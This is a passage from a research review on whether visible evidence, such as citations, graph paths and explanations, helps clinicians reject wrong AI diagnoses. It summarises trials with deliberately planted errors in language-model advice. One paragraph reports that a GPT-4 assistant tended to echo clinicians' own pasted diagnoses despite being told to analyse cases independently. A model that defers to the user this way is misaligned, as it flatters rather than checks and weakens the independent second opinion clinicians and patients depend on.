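Clinical genetics is a partial exception. Geneticists have used lookup programs built on the Human Phenotype Ontology for years, which shows that doctors will adopt a graph when it covers their diseases well and they have few alternatives. However, those programs rank diseases without a language model, and their users are specialists who are used to coding findings. Busy GPs are less likely to adopt such tools.

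### The trial that would answer the question

The missing trial would give doctors one fixed version of a current model in three forms with identical interfaces: the model alone, the model with text passages and their sources, and the model with facts from a curated graph. The trial needs the model alone as a comparison because a strong model may already contain the information in a public graph, as Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found. It needs the text form because a hospital has no reason to pay for a graph if doctors trust well-cited text just as much. Each doctor would use all three forms on different patients, as in the DiagLink study.

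The cases should include both common and rare illnesses, some diseases that the graph doesn't cover, and some patients for whom the tool's suggestion is wrong. For part of the trial, doctors should be free to ignore the tool, because the malaria case suggests that whether they open it matters as much as what it contains.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a supporting citation made physicians more likely to accept correct advice but also less likely to resist incorrect advice. In a trial that measured only trust, both effects would look like success, so researchers would also have to record each doctor's diagnosis before and after seeing the suggestion, how long the case took, and whether the doctor opened the evidence.

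The number of doctors a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a different kind of assistant. The trial's designers calculated that they needed 35 physicians per group to detect a 16-point difference in diagnostic performance. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed, so a trial would need about 140 per group to detect an 8-point difference. It would need about 2,260 per group to detect a 2-point difference, which is the most that public graphs seem to add for strong models on common questions. Having each doctor use every version of the tool would reduce these numbers, but probably not enough to make a 2-point gain in accuracy practical to detect. Larger changes in trust, checking time or reliance would be practical to detect.

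A trial in a simulated clinic would not show whether doctors keep using the tool. Testing that would take several months in real practices, with some randomly assigned to the graph and others to the same model with cited text. Beltrani and colleagues report that many physicians soon stop using language models, so use in the sixth month would be more informative than use in the first week. Researchers could also use the software's logs to measure how often doctors open the facts behind a diagnosis. If doctors hardly ever do, any extra trust in the graph version would come from seeing that evidence is available rather than from its content.

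## Does visible evidence help clinicians reject wrong diagnoses?

Visible evidence seems to help clinicians accept correct diagnoses more than it helps them reject wrong ones. In the most direct study, physicians who thought a citation supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct answer. Explanations have raised accuracy in some experiments and lowered it in others. No published trial appears to have tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice shown with graph paths, so the case for graph paths depends on studies of citations and explanations. There is better evidence for warning clinicians that a particular answer may be wrong, though it comes from only one small trial.

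### Why more trust is not the goal

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* distinguishes trust, a physician's belief that a system is reliable, from reliance, the use of its advice. Either can increase while the physician's decisions get worse.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool suggests diagnoses for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Doctors first see only the diagnoses, and later see the same diagnoses with a list of sources. For simplicity, assume that doctors who reject a correct diagnosis settle on a wrong one, and that doctors who reject a wrong diagnosis find the correct one.

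| | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 | 70 |
| Right advice rejected | 16 | 10 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 4 | 14 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 16 | 6 |
| All advice accepted | 68 | 84 |
| Patients correctly diagnosed | 80 | 76 |

A survey of these doctors would probably find that trust had risen, but four more patients would have the wrong diagnosis.

The result depends on how often the tool is wrong. If it were right about 95 of 100 patients and the doctors accepted and rejected its advice at the same rates, the sources would raise the number of correct diagnoses from 80 to about 85. But the doctors would catch only one or two of the tool's five mistakes, compared with four without the sources.

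In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 short invented cases each. Every case came with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and the researchers had made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong. The clinicians rejected 16% of the right recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones.

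Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. They came from a paid online panel, and nobody verified their qualifications. The tool was also wrong far more often than a current model would be on cases like these.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

A 2023 *JAMA* study by Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty diagnostic model, though the model read images and did not produce language. The 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases of sudden breathing failure that included chest X-rays, and got 73% right on their own. Seeing predictions from a deliberately biased model, which for example favoured pneumonia in patients over 80, cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also showed a heat map of the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy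 fell by 9.1 points, which was not a significantly smaller drop.

In a 2024 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Goh and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which physicians had access to good advice but got little from it. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians each had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who had only the usual resources, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial by the same group, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer.

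In a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, researchers planted errors in a language model's diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases.

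| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These scores are averages over all six cases. If the three cases without errors were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about twice as large. The trial shows that physicians with AI training can still follow wrong advice, but it can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

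Physicians can also fail to notice that a tool is getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with a system whose reliability declined during the experiment. Their trust ratings fell a little, but afterwards only six reported noticing the decline, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. A hospital therefore can't count on its doctors to notice when its graph is out of date.

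Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring, though it is indirect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot were hard to distinguish from other doctors' notes. This suggests the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the notes would also have been similar if the doctors had mostly ignored the chatbot, and the comparison did not measure what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

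### What explanations change

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help. The other three saw GPT-4's answer as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

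The researchers reported separately how often radiologists followed right and wrong diagnoses. The ranges below cover both right and wrong explanations from GPT-4.

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
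| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The figures for the list count only its top diagnosis. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 points higher than those without help. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them spot the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did follow wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw a plain diagnosis with hardly any explanation. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the plain diagnosis came from cases where the model was right.

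Part of that advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. Among cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit. The radiologists also don't seem to have examined the reasoning closely, because they followed right diagnoses 94% of the time even when the explanation was wrong.

The result for the list is a reason for caution about showing competing diagnoses, which had seemed a sensible remedy for misleading graph paths. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. The three versions were also wrong about different cases, which may explain some of the difference.

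Earlier research is no clearer. Jackson, Brown and colleagues reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026). Thirteen of the studies measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Only three of the 45 studies used language models and only two took place in real clinics, so the review mostly covers heat maps and similar explanations of image software.

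### What citations change

The study closest to the question of sources is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The researchers built a tool called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and then answers with citations. They gave 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, a physician:

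1. answered alone;
2. saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, and judged whether each passage supported the answer;
3. kept or changed the original answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The researchers then grouped the questions on which the physician and CORA disagreed according to whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

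| Situation | A passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians who judged a passage unsupportive nearly always resisted the wrong answer, so reading the sources can help. But 15 of 23 physicians' right answers were lost when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

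Physicians had reason to take a supportive passage seriously, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found one and on 66% of the others. But a passage can be about the right disease without showing that the answer is right, and physicians could not reliably tell such passages from ones that did support the answer.

The percentages for wrong advice are based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read the cited passages more generously, in which case the citation did not cause the change of mind. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether physicians would have followed the same wrong advice without them.

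The paper also mentions an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in a model's answers. The participants were not medical experts, and they reported their trust without making medical decisions.

### Are graph paths easier to check than prose?

One argument for graph paths is that they are easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. A doctor can read a triple in a few seconds, but a paragraph from an article may take a minute and contain several claims.

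Zhou and colleagues' DiagLink ranks facts from a knowledge graph by relevance and importance and lets the physician open more of them step by step. It also labels each item as coming from the patient, the language model, the graph or a physician, so a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can go straight to the parts the model supplied.

The argument against is that a triple helps with the part of checking a diagnosis that is already easy, confirming general medical facts. If a tool wrongly suggested heart failure for the tired woman with dark skin, a GP could confirm in seconds that heart failure causes fatigue and low sodium. The GP might then feel that she had checked the diagnosis, when she had checked only those two facts.

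CORA's wrong answers were most persuasive when a passage seemed to fit them. Graph software selects triples because they connect the patient's findings to the suggested disease, so nearly every triple will seem to fit it. A prose passage may also include the exception that rules the disease out.

Graph paths probably make false facts easier to catch, but they may make it harder to catch wrong conclusions drawn from true facts. With a strong model, that loss would outweigh the gain, because physicians in the study by Kim and colleagues attributed most of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning.

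Checking also takes time that doctors may not have. CORA's researchers expected the 16 questions to take 20 to 30 minutes, or under two minutes each. They had also highlighted the relevant sentences and required physicians to judge every passage before continuing. A GP with a patient in the room would have no highlighted sentences and would not be required to check each passage. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that checking a full answer would take longer than the consultation, even with a graph. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, links overreliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found very reassuring.

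### Novices and experts

Experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice, but experienced clinicians can still be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

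| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Jackson and colleagues also found that experts generally trusted AI less, and in two studies experts followed wrong advice less often. A bad tool therefore does experts less harm, but they may also benefit less from a good one. The evidence on benefits is mixed. In the orthopaedic study by Li and colleagues, physicians of intermediate rank improved by 27 points after seeing a model's suggestions and senior physicians by 25, a difference that was not significant.

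Specialists are not safe in their own field either, since CORA's users all worked in dermatology.

### Designs meant to help

Asking doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the model's is a popular safeguard. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested it with 70 US clinicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate, using the same cases as Goh's 2024 trial. Some clinicians saw the model's assessment before forming their own, while others answered first. Both groups could then read a summary comparing the two assessments, with evidence for and against each diagnosis.

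Clinicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the model's assessment. Those who saw the model's assessment first scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%. Answering first took about a minute longer per case. The researchers did not plant errors in the model's assessments, so the trial doesn't show which order helps clinicians reject wrong advice.

When clinicians answer first, their answers can also influence the model. The clinicians pasted their answers into the chat with the case, and the model tended to agree with them even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when they were in the chat, and 3% when they weren't. A hospital could avoid this by having the software run the model on the case before giving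 it the doctor's diagnosis.

Other studies don't suggest that recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice is enough by itself. CORA's users always answered first, and many still gave up correct answers. In the experiment with the declining system, three physicians in each group noticed the problem, whether the group answered first or saw the AI's advice first. DiagLink's test of hiding the suggestions at first was too small to show a difference.

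Patients may care whether a doctor makes a judgement before consulting AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, lay people read about a consultation, and their dislike of diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor made an independent judgement before looking at the AI's output. Their reactions aren't evidence of whether doctors make fewer mistakes this way.

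Showing evidence against a diagnosis, such as findings it doesn't explain, would address the weakness of graph paths more directly. Everett and colleagues included conflicting evidence in their summaries but tested the summaries only as part of the whole system. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The model left out the summary in 10% of that group's cases. Software that lists unexplained findings from the graph would be more dependable, provided the graph records which findings a disease rarely causes.

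The best direct evidence supports case-specific warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score averaged ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

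The warning worked on planted errors, which other models may catch easily. It would work less well on mistakes that models share, like the eight diagnoses that every AI system missed in the Polish study. The trial also can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure. Still, a knowledge graph could provide a similar warning, for example by turning the light red when the suggested disease doesn't explain the most informative findings.

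A tool can also report that its graph has no answer, as the one Saidu and Wall tested did. This prevents the tool from citing irrelevant facts but could make it much less useful. CORA's software rated the evidence it found as sufficient for only 45% of 4,855 questions, so a version that answered only those would have left more than half unanswered.

When a tool regularly declines to answer for lack of evidence, doctors may also trust its other answers too much and check them less carefully. The physicians in the CORA study saw only questions that had passed the check for sufficient evidence, and CORA was still wrong on about one in seven of the questions eligible for the study. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which showing the AI's level of certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when that level was high.
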